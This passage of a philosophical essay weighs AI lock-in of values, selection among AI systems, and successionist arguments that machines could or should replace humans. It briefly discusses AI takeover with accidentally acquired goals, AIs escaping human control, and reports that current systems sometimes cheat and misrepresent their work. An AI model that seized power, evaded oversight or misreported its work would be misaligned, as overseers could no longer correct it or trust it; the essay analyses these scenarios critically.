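Most of this gain comes from the yearly repair. Without it, damage would accumulate, and after about 690 years there would be an even chance that most of the five files were corrupt, the same as the chance that a single file would be. With repair, nine files would fail about once in eight trillion years. These figures overstate the danger from random damage, because if three of the five files were damaged at random, they would almost certainly differ from one another, while the two intact ones would still match.

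But the calculation assumes that the files fail independently. Five vaults may run the same software or have the same administrator. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something corrupts every file at once, the scheme will fail about once in a million years, however many copies it has. Using different hardware and software in each vault would help, though it would be hard to prove that they had no flaw in common.

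If the goal itself contained a mistake, every copy would preserve the mistake perfectly, and the government would have locked in something that nobody wanted.

### Goals that need interpreting

Developers can't yet be sure what goals their systems have, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they are still some way from being able to. An AI that took power with goals it had picked up by accident in training wouldn't need humans to solve this problem, but it would have a similar problem being sure of the goals of any more capable successor it built.

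A goal is also harder to store than a file. Whatever goals today's AI systems have are spread across the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and further learning changes those numbers, so the keepers would have to store the whole neural network. In the scheme that MacAskill takes from Finnveden and colleagues, an AGI enforces a constitution, and its keepers periodically reload the original AGI to check that the working versions still serve the same goals. He compares this to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant.

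The original AGI might need new technology explained to it before it could apply the constitution, just as Madison would before ruling on a case about the internet. Suppose the constitution tells the AGI to protect every human being, and a century later people start to upload their minds. The AGI may have no settled view on whether an upload is a human being. Its answer may depend on how its keepers explain the technology, so two identical copies that hear different explanations may give different rulings. Error correction can't prevent this, because no data have changed.

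One way round the problem is to lock in a procedure. MacAskill counts values as persisting even if they include a recipe for their own revision. A constitution could require a thousand randomly chosen citizens to decide who counts as human, and the AGI could enforce their rulings for ever. The procedure would then be permanent, though the values it produced might not be. MacAskill also expects society to approach technological maturity eventually, when it has discovered essentially everything it could. There would then be few surprises left to interpret, but the goals would have to last through all the discoveries made before then.

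A regime could go further and suppress any reasoning that might lead to a change of values. That would probably end philosophy. It might also hold back technology, since people can hardly decide how to use uploading without asking whether an upload is the same person as the original. A government that did this would be at a disadvantage against any rivals it had.

Crude goals look easier to lock in than subtle ones. "Let nobody else have weapons" will probably need less interpretation in a thousand years than "let people flourish". This is a reason to doubt that AGI could preserve nuanced values perfectly, if preserving them includes applying them to new cases as the people who chose them would have wanted.

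### Selection among AIs

Competition could change a successor's values even if each AI tried to keep its own. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and that AIs will form such a population. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The less scrupulous AI has every option the law-abiding one has and a few more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become so short that millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime. The systems under the loosest constraints would then improve fastest and "drift the furthest away from their intended nature". That pace is a conjecture, since a full generation of a leading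 model still takes months.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile animals. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs if customers prefer helpful ones. But they accept that Hendrycks would have a point if superintelligent AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human control.

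In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes this as agreement that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Companies mostly control reproduction today, since they decide which models to train and release. If humans lost control of AI, they would also lose the ability to make those decisions.

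The domestication argument is a good answer to the claim that AIs will become selfish, but it does little to show that their values will stay the same, since breeders changed wolves enough to produce poodles. Customers who preferred helpful AIs this year might prefer flattering ones next year, and the population of AIs would then change to match.

Exact copying would preserve values better, because selection cannot favor some members of a population over others when all are identical. But identical AIs may still have to compete with others that have changed. An AI could try to keep its values from putting it at a disadvantage by devoting all its resources to growth now and pursuing what it cares about later, when it is safe. Its values would then survive the competition but have no effect until the competition ended.

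Selection could also make values last without anyone enforcing them. If the same traits, such as a drive to gain resources, gave an advantage everywhere, values would change until those traits had spread and then stay stable for as long as the competition lasted.

### Bostrom's whimper

An outcome can be irrevocable even if nobody has locked it in. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes a "whimper", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree. He contrasts this with a "shriek", in which posthumans exist but realise only an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable, as would happen if a tyrant locked in his own tastes.

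Bostrom's route to a whimper runs roughly as follows:

1. Uploaded minds and AIs can reproduce almost instantly, so they can evolve much faster than humans do.
2. What we value may not be what pays best in their economy.
3. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy, will therefore grow more slowly than those who spend nothing on them.
4. Unless someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists will eventually die out.

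An obvious objection is that evolution produced play, which people value. Bostrom answers that play presumably evolved because it was useful, and that nothing guarantees that useful activities in future will be ones we value, or that they will even involve consciousness.

If their property were secure, the hobbyists would survive, but their share of wealth would shrink. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and grow by 2% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After 500 years they would be about 20,000 times richer but own less than 1% of the total. Bostrom leaves open whether this would count as a whimper. The hobbyists might have very good lives, provided the majority never took their property.

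He offers the argument as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that hobbies use enough resources to matter. If they used a millionth of a civilisation's resources, the difference in growth would be tiny and could take millions of years to have much effect. But the argument for lock-in also concerns timescales that long.

Societies could counter the drift by taxing the non-hobbyists. But a society that did this alone would fall behind the others, so the tax would have to apply everywhere.

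### A single highest decision-maker

This is one reason Bostrom is interested in singletons. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. A moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else might also qualify. A singleton can contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. If a superintelligent singleton only kept the peace, its citizens might hardly notice it.

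A singleton doesn't have to lock anything in. A democratic world republic, for example, would be a singleton that could change its values at every election. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable.

Bostrom thinks such a world order could avoid arms races and harmful evolution, and might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. But he also notes that a bad singleton would have no outside source of help. When a single state adopts a ruinous system today, its people may emigrate, other states may overtake or invade it, and their example may encourage reformers.

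Nick Bostrom considers it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human organisations have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. That trend is real but uneven. Empires have also broken up into smaller states, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193.

Competition might also stop without a singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did with the rise of agriculture. He names three conditions that could in principle prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defenders.

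Each measure against drift has a counterpart among the ways Forethought's essay describes for values to last. A dominant power could impose an AGI-enforced constitution. Two countries could sign a treaty that AGIs enforced for ever, provided each could inspect the other's military AIs closely enough to know what they would do. If defence were always much easier than attack, every country could keep its own values indefinitely. So the measures that would keep a civilisation from drifting could also lock in a mistake, depending on what the people in charge chose to leave open to change.

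### What could become settled this century

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path dependence" for effects of present choices that could easily not have happened, are likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future will be. He is answering people who think that, extinction aside, the effects of present choices "wash out" over very long periods.

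This is broader than lock-in as most people would understand it. Suppose either the United States or China could become the dominant power by building superintelligence first. The winner might then change its form of government many times, so no particular institution would be permanent. People might still have reason to expect a better future if one country won rather than the other.

The events that he thinks could have such effects, and considers fairly likely within present lifetimes, include:

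- the creation of AGI-enforced institutions;
- a global concentration of power;
- widespread settlement of space;
- the first immortal beings;
- the widespread design of new beings, whose makers choose their preferences;
- the ability of people to rewrite their own beliefs and preferences.

Values could become permanent without a dictator. Parents who could choose their children's moral views might all choose conventional ones, ending the process by which each generation corrects the last. A believer might make his faith immune to evidence to prove his loyalty, and others might feel pressure to do the same.

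Societies have changed constantly throughout history, which seems to be evidence against his view. He replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always stops. The analogy shows only that constant change can end. A roulette ball stops because of friction, so his case depends on whether immortality, a halt in discovery and the end of conquest would stop societies from changing. Each would remove something that has driven change in the past, but none has happened yet.

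MacAskill also argues that a government wouldn't need to start with the technology for permanent rule. It could secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government could last for ever only if its risk of losing power fell fast enough from one stage to the next. With a constant 10% risk at each stage, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

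He rightly cites political purges under Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot as evidence that people who gain power try to entrench it. But foreign armies overthrew both Hitler and Pol Pot, which suggests that entrenchment is much harder while powerful outsiders exist.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely possible futures differ in how good they are, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects this century's events to settle much, but not most, of what is now open. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement rather than the output of a model, but it is a useful alternative to treating lock-in as either certain or impossible.

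### Distant settlements

The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a successor would have to leave the solar system to preserve its values for trillions. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands to cross the galaxy. No central government could supervise settlements at such distances, and their values might diverge. By Bostrom's definition, a government on Earth isn't a singleton if independent colonies are within reach of it.

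Settlers could try to prevent divergence by sending the same AGI everywhere, with backup copies and error correction in each settlement. If 100 billion star systems each kept a set of five copies, and each set failed on average once in 100 million years, about a thousand systems would diverge every year. With nine copies each, one system would diverge about every eighty years. At that rate, only a tiny fraction would have diverged after a million years. But a shared flaw could affect far more, and settlements might interpret the same goal differently even if their copies were intact.

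A few stray settlements would matter more if they could spread. MacAskill thinks that star systems may be very easy to defend. If so, a stray system couldn't conquer its neighbours, nor could they correct it, and different values would persist across the galaxy permanently. If attack were easier than defence, a single stray system that was good at conquest could end the uniformity of the rest. Selection could also favour expansion before any fighting began, because settlers who used all their resources to send out more probes would reach the empty systems first.

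In the patchwork, much would depend on who owned what at the start. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill expects the choice between such rules to come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because he estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond it, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

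## Whether humanity would continue in its successors

A successor that settled the galaxy might last for trillions of years. Whether humanity would have lasted that long depends on what "humanity" means and on how the successor is connected to the people alive today.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines several ways in which humans could die out, including these:

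- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears and never comes back.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears for good and leaves no successors to take its place.
- Normative extinction: humans leave successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If genetic engineers created a new species of ageless people and the last ordinary humans later died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same would be true if people built intelligent machines and then dwindled away, or even if an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips killed everyone, because the AI would itself be a successor. Torres classes the paperclip case as normative extinction.

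Terminal extinction is irreversible by definition. If a successor rebuilt humans from stored genomes after a thousand years, the extinction would not have been terminal, though until then even the successor might not have known whether it was. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, also gives a minimal definition, by which humanity is extinct if it existed at one time and doesn't exist at some later time. This definition doesn't require permanence, so the rebuilt humans would have come back from extinction.

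Avoiding final extinction isn't enough for humanity to continue, since replacement by the paperclip maker would avoid it too. A successor also needs some connection to humans. Kind, conscious and artistic aliens who found the Earth empty and settled here might have every quality anyone could ask for, but they wouldn't continue humanity, because they would have no such connection.

### Narrow and broad meanings of "humanity"

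Most people use "humanity" in the narrow sense, to mean *Homo sapiens*. The broad sense also includes some or all of the species' successors. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whom Torres quotes, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life".

Suppose the last human dies peacefully in 2300 and leaves behind a civilisation of conscious machines that people built. In the narrow sense, humanity is extinct. It has survived by Bostrom's definition, and also by Greaves and MacAskill's if the machines count as descendants and matter morally as much as people do. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must never happen but want opposite outcomes. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) imagines one person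 who wants to preserve the species and another who would actively replace it with a "superior" one.

If the machines had killed everyone instead, humanity would still have survived under the broad definitions. But Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and a broad definition changes only how the state is described. Over eight billion people would have died, and Torres accepts that someone who uses "humanity" broadly could still call this a horrible catastrophe.

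Bostrom's definition requires no connection to humans. If octopuses evolved high intelligence fifty million years after the last human died, they would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so under his definition humanity would exist again. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this by requiring descent, though they would still need to explain what makes a machine a descendant.

These definitions also affect public arguments. Elon Musk has written that the real battle is between "extinctionists" and "humanists", and he sides with the humanists. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* counts him among the extinctionists because his company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI, and the article predicts that the resulting posthumans will marginalise or eliminate ordinary people. On this view, Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who calls digital life the next step in "cosmic evolution",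 disagree only about which successor takes over.

A person with a brain implant is still a member of *Homo sapiens* and presumably still the same person. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, notes that many people who want posthumans to take over reject succession by a separate AI and want the posthumans to be "extensions of us". They hope to survive the transition themselves, which distinguishes their view from Page's even if *Homo sapiens* disappears either way.

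Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that humanity could end even if *Homo sapiens* survived, for example if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason. She also rejects the idea that humanity consists only of abilities and achievements, since machines might then continue it without any humans. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by machines would end it even if the machines could do everything people do.

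She admits that anyone who includes bodies has to explain why they matter. Her answer draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it may make no difference which species writes the symphonies, but it matters to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. That explains why many people today would feel a loss. But these feelings can change. A widow who talked every evening with an upload of her husband might feel closer to it than to most humans.

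Including flourishing also has an odd result. If a world dictatorship made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would count as having ended and begun again. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible century.

### Four possible links

At least four kinds of connection might make a successor a continuation of humanity:

- biological descent, through reproduction;
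- technical descent, through a manufacturing or design process that humans began;
- inherited culture, including language, knowledge, customs and values;
- continuity of individual minds, in which particular people live on.

They come apart in the following cases.

| Successor | Biological descent | Technical descent | Inherited culture | Individual minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose brain tissue surgeons gradually replace | Yes | Yes, for the new parts | Yes | Probably |
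| Uploads | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| AI trained on human writing | No | Yes | In part | No |
| AI trained on no human material | No | Yes | Hardly any | No |

Every successor in the table has technical descent, so that can't be why some of them seem closer to humanity than others. Technical descent is also a very easy condition to meet. Roden's definition of a wide human descendant, for example, includes a toothbrush.

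Humanity has so far continued through biological descent, which can carry on through a change of species. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species of *Homo*, Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider humanity extinct. But descent alone may not be enough for humanity to continue. She discusses a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks that the species would survive but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

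### Replacing a brain, or copying it

Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a woman's original brain cells every month with electronic parts that do the same work. After eight years and four months, none are left. She has kept her memories, friends and language, and there was no month in which she obviously stopped being herself.

The slow pace doesn't prove that nothing was lost, since people can go blind gradually. Her own testimony wouldn't settle the matter either, because if the parts reproduce everything her brain cells did, she will say she is conscious whether or not she is. But if the parts support consciousness, this is the strongest case in the table, because she was born to human parents, grew up among people and is still there.

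It wouldn't even end the species. The surgeons have changed her brain and left her genes alone, so any children she has will be born with ordinary brains. *Homo sapiens* would disappear only if people also stopped having such children.

Uploading is harder to judge because the original person can survive it. Suppose a scan copies Maria's brain without harming her, and the copy runs as a program with all her memories. If Maria then became fatally ill, few people would say that she would lose nothing by dying, even though the program would keep running. Bostrom says a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, but a program could have all of these and still be a different person.

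Many philosophers connect survival with psychological continuity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) describes this as a sufficiently robust chain of connections between a person's beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states at different times. The chain doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which nobody has. After the scan, both Maria and the program are continuous in this way with the woman who walked into the clinic, but because there are two of them, they can't both be her.

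Humanity could continue even if uploads are only copies of the people scanned. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, and humanity is still here. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlasts its trees as long as new ones grow. A population of conscious uploads who remembered human childhoods, spoke human languages and still celebrated birthdays would have a strong claim to be continuing human culture, even if everyone who had been scanned was dead.

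Erler describes a "benign" form of extinction in which humanity disappears but its members live on as a posthuman species. If uploading preserves people, *Homo sapiens* could become extinct without anyone dying.

### What an AI inherits from human writing

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people at an invitation-only 2025 symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" argued that humanity would live on in AI because AI had learned from human text. But one speaker there, former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI could be "just a tool for us".

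The argument does establish a connection between humanity and its possible successors. A language model has absorbed human vocabulary, legal reasoning, recipes and jokes, and its answers depend on them. If such systems succeeded humanity, human writing would continue to affect what happened on Earth.

But knowing a culture is different from carrying it on. Egyptologists can read hieroglyphs and name the gods, but nobody thinks ancient Egyptian religion survives in them. Similarly, an AI could read every book in the world and then turn everyone into paperclips, so learning from human text is not enough to make an AI a continuation of humanity.

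Much of culture also consists of things people do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would be lost with humanity. An AI could store the words and music of every wedding song even if there were never another wedding. Most people who have ever lived left no writing, so they would influence the AI only indirectly, if at all.

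The inheritance might also shrink over time. Suppose each generation of AI took half its training material from the generation before and produced the other half itself. If the first generation learned only from human writing, the human share would be about a tenth of one percent ten generations later. But gradual change alone doesn't end a culture. Few English speakers today can read *Beowulf* in the original, yet the English never died out.

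The argument would be more convincing if AI systems had lived among people for generations, taken part in their customs and come to care about them. An adopted child continues a family without biological descent because the family brings the child up. A model trained on text is more like a stranger who has read the family's letters, since it has learned about people from their writing without living among them.

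AI can also learn a good deal without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, though people had invented chess and given it the rules. An AI that learned only from sensors and simulated physics would inherit even less from humans. If it flourished, humans would have caused something good, but it would be strange to say that they had survived.

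### Silicon successors for a dead planet

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose that people consider building artificial successors in case the Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They have in mind an AI system, rather than uploaded human minds, that would be instructed to behave as humans typically do and given as much knowledge as possible. Its links to humanity would therefore be technical descent and inherited culture.

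In a commentary, the philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether creating such beings could have any value. If only things that can feel have value in themselves, unfeeling machines have none. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the machines could still be useful as witnesses to what humans had done, and as researchers who might one day make conscious machines or repeat the natural processes that first produced conscious life. This is a fair reply, but the value then depends on the research succeeding, because otherwise no conscious being would ever read the record the machines kept.

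Lavazza and Vilaça also doubt that the successors would have to be categorically different from humans. They cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 took a personality questionnaire and tests of trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. Its results closely resembled those of people sampled at random from many countries. This is some evidence that the model inherited human culture, since it learned from human text. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a humanlike mind, because an actor can also answer a questionnaire in character.

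Lavazza and Vilaça want the successors to inherit the best human dispositions, but without some of the selfishness and aggression. People disagree about which dispositions are best, so they suggest that machine learning could help choose them. Glannon wondered whether machines that reliably chose well would lose the "freedom to fall". Lavazza and Vilaça answer that no machine is infallible, and that the successors would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment. They agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee better successors, because the standards would still be human.

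Selection also puts two of their aims in tension. Successors that faithfully reproduced human character would sometimes be selfish, and the more the designers improved them, the less they would resemble the people they were meant to continue.

Erler objects that the proposal accepts extinction too readily, when the same effort could go into preventing it. The proposal might also fail if a rogue superintelligence caused the extinction, since it could stop anyone from building the successors. A friendly AI strong enough to prevent that interference should also be able to save the humans.

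In reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, compare the successors they propose to an insurance policy. People can try to prevent extinction and prepare for it at the same time, much as they can install smoke alarms and insure the house. They add that an AI built to save humanity could go wrong too. The first point answers Erler only if preparing successors doesn't take much away from prevention. The policy is also more like life insurance than house insurance, because it doesn't restore what was lost and is worth buying only if somebody is left to benefit.

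Erler doubts that unconscious successors would be persons. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that successors might be psychologically continuous with humans without having any experiences. Erler grants that this is coherent if beliefs and memories are defined purely by what they do in a system. People might then survive human extinction as unconscious machines, and even keep gaining knowledge or finish their novels. But Erler suspects that few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who could play the piano well, and recommends that anyone who takes the proposal seriously aim for conscious successors.

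Lavazza and Vilaça partly accept this. They suggest hybrid successors that combine digital devices with brain organoids, small models of the brain grown from human cells. This would add some human biology, and perhaps consciousness. But organoids are carbon-based, so they would need a sealed habitat on a planet where nothing carbon-based can live. Anyone who could keep human brain tissue alive in such a habitat for centuries might also be able to keep a few human beings alive.

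### What would be gone for good

Which losses would be irreversible depends on which link between humanity and its successors matters. Consider again the last human, who dies in 2300 and leaves conscious machines behind. If biological descent matters, the human line has ended, and only the machines could restart it. If the continuity of individual minds matters, everyone who died without an upload is gone, but they would also be gone if humanity had carried on. If technical descent matters, nothing has been lost as long as one machine is still running.

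For someone who cares about culture, much depends on what the machines do with it. The philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torres also quotes, thought that human extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had died before it, because nobody would remember them. Machines that read old diaries with interest could spare the diarists that second death, but unconscious machines that merely stored the diaries probably could not.

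The links also break at different times. A mind is lost when a person dies, and a language is lost when the last person who could teach it dies. A species can be doomed while thousands of its members are still alive, because a population that is too small lacks the genetic diversity to persist. Torres gives estimates of the smallest viable human population ranging from 150 to 40,000. A successor that kept 40,000 humans in reserve could therefore prevent terminal extinction even on the most cautious estimate. But people now speak about 7,000 languages, so the reserve would average fewer than six speakers per language.

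## Whether better successors ought to replace humans

Someone could think that conscious machines would have nothing to do with humanity and still think that the Earth would be better off with them. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can build beings with much better lives. Little in his argument depends on whether those beings would count as a continuation of humanity. It runs as follows:

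1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave human failings out of them.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
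4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being in artificial lives than in human ones.
5. Humans could die out at little cost to anyone alive at the time.
6. So once such beings are possible, people should engineer the extinction of their own species and devote its resources to them.

Shiller limits this conclusion in several ways. He rules out force, and nobody would have to kill themselves. Humans could be replaced because parents choose artificial children, or because each generation is much smaller than the last. He wouldn't stop anyone from having human children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to carry on. He says only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. He also allows that a few small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity.

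Such a plan could be very slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to dwindle to one. For most of that time, people could reverse the plan by having bigger families. Once the successors owned most of the land, they would also have to give some of it back.

### Consciousness and character

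Shiller mostly assumes the first premise. In a footnote, he points out that engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If neurons control behaviour, the right arrangement of artificial neurons would act as people do, and he thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that it also had experiences.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. On his view, conscious successors of some kind are possible, but people could easily build unconscious ones by mistake.

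Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether they had created a mind, but says that this leaves the moral question untouched. It still makes a large difference to the decision. Suppose the successors would have *k* times as much well-being as humans if they were conscious and none if they weren't, and *p* is the probability that they are. Replacement then raises expected well-being only if

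$$pk>1$$

If the successors had a one-in-ten chance of being conscious, replacing humans would have the higher expected value only if conscious successors' lives were together worth more than ten times the human lives they replaced. One can easily suppose that machines filling the galaxy would have lives worth billions of times as much. Even a one-in-a-million chance of consciousness would then seem to justify ending humanity, which is a good reason not to settle the matter by expected value alone. If humans and machines lived side by side, a wrong guess about machine consciousness would matter less.

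The second premise also looks weaker than it did in 2017. Shiller blames human failings, such as ageing, wanting things we can't have and being cruel to one another, on evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. But Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems, which didn't evolve, sometimes cheat and misrepresent their work. Training rewards results, and cheating can produce them. This doesn't refute Shiller, who was thinking of what people might build by the end of the century, but it suggests that bad character has more than one source.

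He says the case for replacement gets much of its strength from all the later generations, because the advantages of a perpetual utopia would keep accruing. So he has to assume that the successors' good character would last beyond the first generation. If Hendrycks is right about selection among AIs, competition could erode that character.

Some people object that beings without weaknesses would have shallower lives, since much of what people value involves overcoming difficulties. Shiller answers that designers could give their creations whatever imperfections were good for them, including death, gambling problems or neurotic insecurity that makes them repeatedly fail at love. I see no good answer to this, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery.

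The reply depends on the designers knowing what a good life is, because any mistake they made about this would recur in every life they designed.

### What people owe to future generations

Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by comparing it with a prohibition that most people accept. It seems wrong to heat the climate for a modest economic gain if this greatly harms the people of the next century. But large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a hotter century would contain mostly different people from a cooler one. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because they would never have existed without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

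Shiller concludes that if the policy is wrong, it must be because it leads to less overall well-being than another policy would. He thinks that if people have a reason not to choose the lower level of well-being, they should have a matching reason to choose the higher one. He adds that nearly every far-reaching policy does some harm in the distant future, so a morality that counted only harms might forbid policies that do good on the whole.

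Someone could accept the climate example and still reject the next step. Perhaps people owe future generations decent lives rather than the best possible lives. Ordinary human lives could meet that standard even if machines would have been happier, while lives spent in extreme heat and hunger would not. On this view, it is hard to say where the line falls, or why it would be wrong to leave people merely comfortable when they could have been rich. But the view does explain why it would be wrong to cause the worst climate outcomes, without implying anything about replacing the species.

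Shiller also likens his argument to Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu meant it for medical choices in ordinary reproduction. If the principle covered every child a couple could bring into the world, a couple with a family history of depression should use eggs and sperm from happier strangers. Some couples might do so, but few people think less of those who don't. Shiller could reply that he is describing a reason, not a duty, and that the stakes are far higher when the benefits last forever. Even so, parents often set this kind of reason aside.

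### Room for both

A less drastic option is to improve humans. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting again, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. An American uses about 10,000 watts of power in all, while the brain uses about 20. If a machine could have an equally good life on 100 watts, the power one American uses would support a hundred machines.

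This reasoning is plausible on a crowded planet but much less so for a civilisation that can leave it. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines that didn't need air or soil could use the rest, and they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans. Someone who wanted as much well-being as possible would still want that last two-billionth, but taking it would mean giving up a species for a tiny gain.

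Shiller considers the objection that humans, like giant pandas, add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, that a world with fewer people could return land to other species, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. The last reply raises a problem for his token human communities, whose members would be worse off than their neighbours for the sake of variety.

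The cost of supporting humans rather than successors could also become a political issue long before anyone proposed extinction. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people might come to depend on a government income at a time when the same resources could simulate perhaps millions of "morally superior virtual beings".

Replacing humans could harm the last generations. Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would become detached from much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar, who wants humanity to die out, thinks the final generation might be so miserable that creating some extra people to ease the decline could be justified. Torres discusses both arguments. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. That might help, though people can be lonely among newcomers who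 have replaced their neighbors.

### Predicting succession and approving of it

Other successionists say less about well-being and more about where the universe is heading. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. But something natural need not be desirable. Shiller, for example, puts ageing first among the defects of human life.

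Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, has a fuller argument. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons why succession is inevitable:

- no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view;
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at human-level intelligence;
- over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

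The last of these is doubtful among humans, since the most intelligent people are not usually in charge, but it is more plausible between species. Sutton's conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, so even if he is right, machines may not replace people.

Sutton goes further in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk. He suggests seeing AI as an unavoidable stage in the universe's history and concludes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But even if AI is unavoidable, that isn't a reason to embrace it. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody has a duty to welcome that. If succession were certain, people would also have less reason to work for it, because it would happen anyway.

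Sutton gave Patel better reasons. He argued that building intelligence would be a great success because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. He also argued that designers who understood intelligence could change and improve it, whereas parents produce intelligent children without understanding how it works. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

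Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change would follow. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said he wanted change to be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, most people won't have chosen it.

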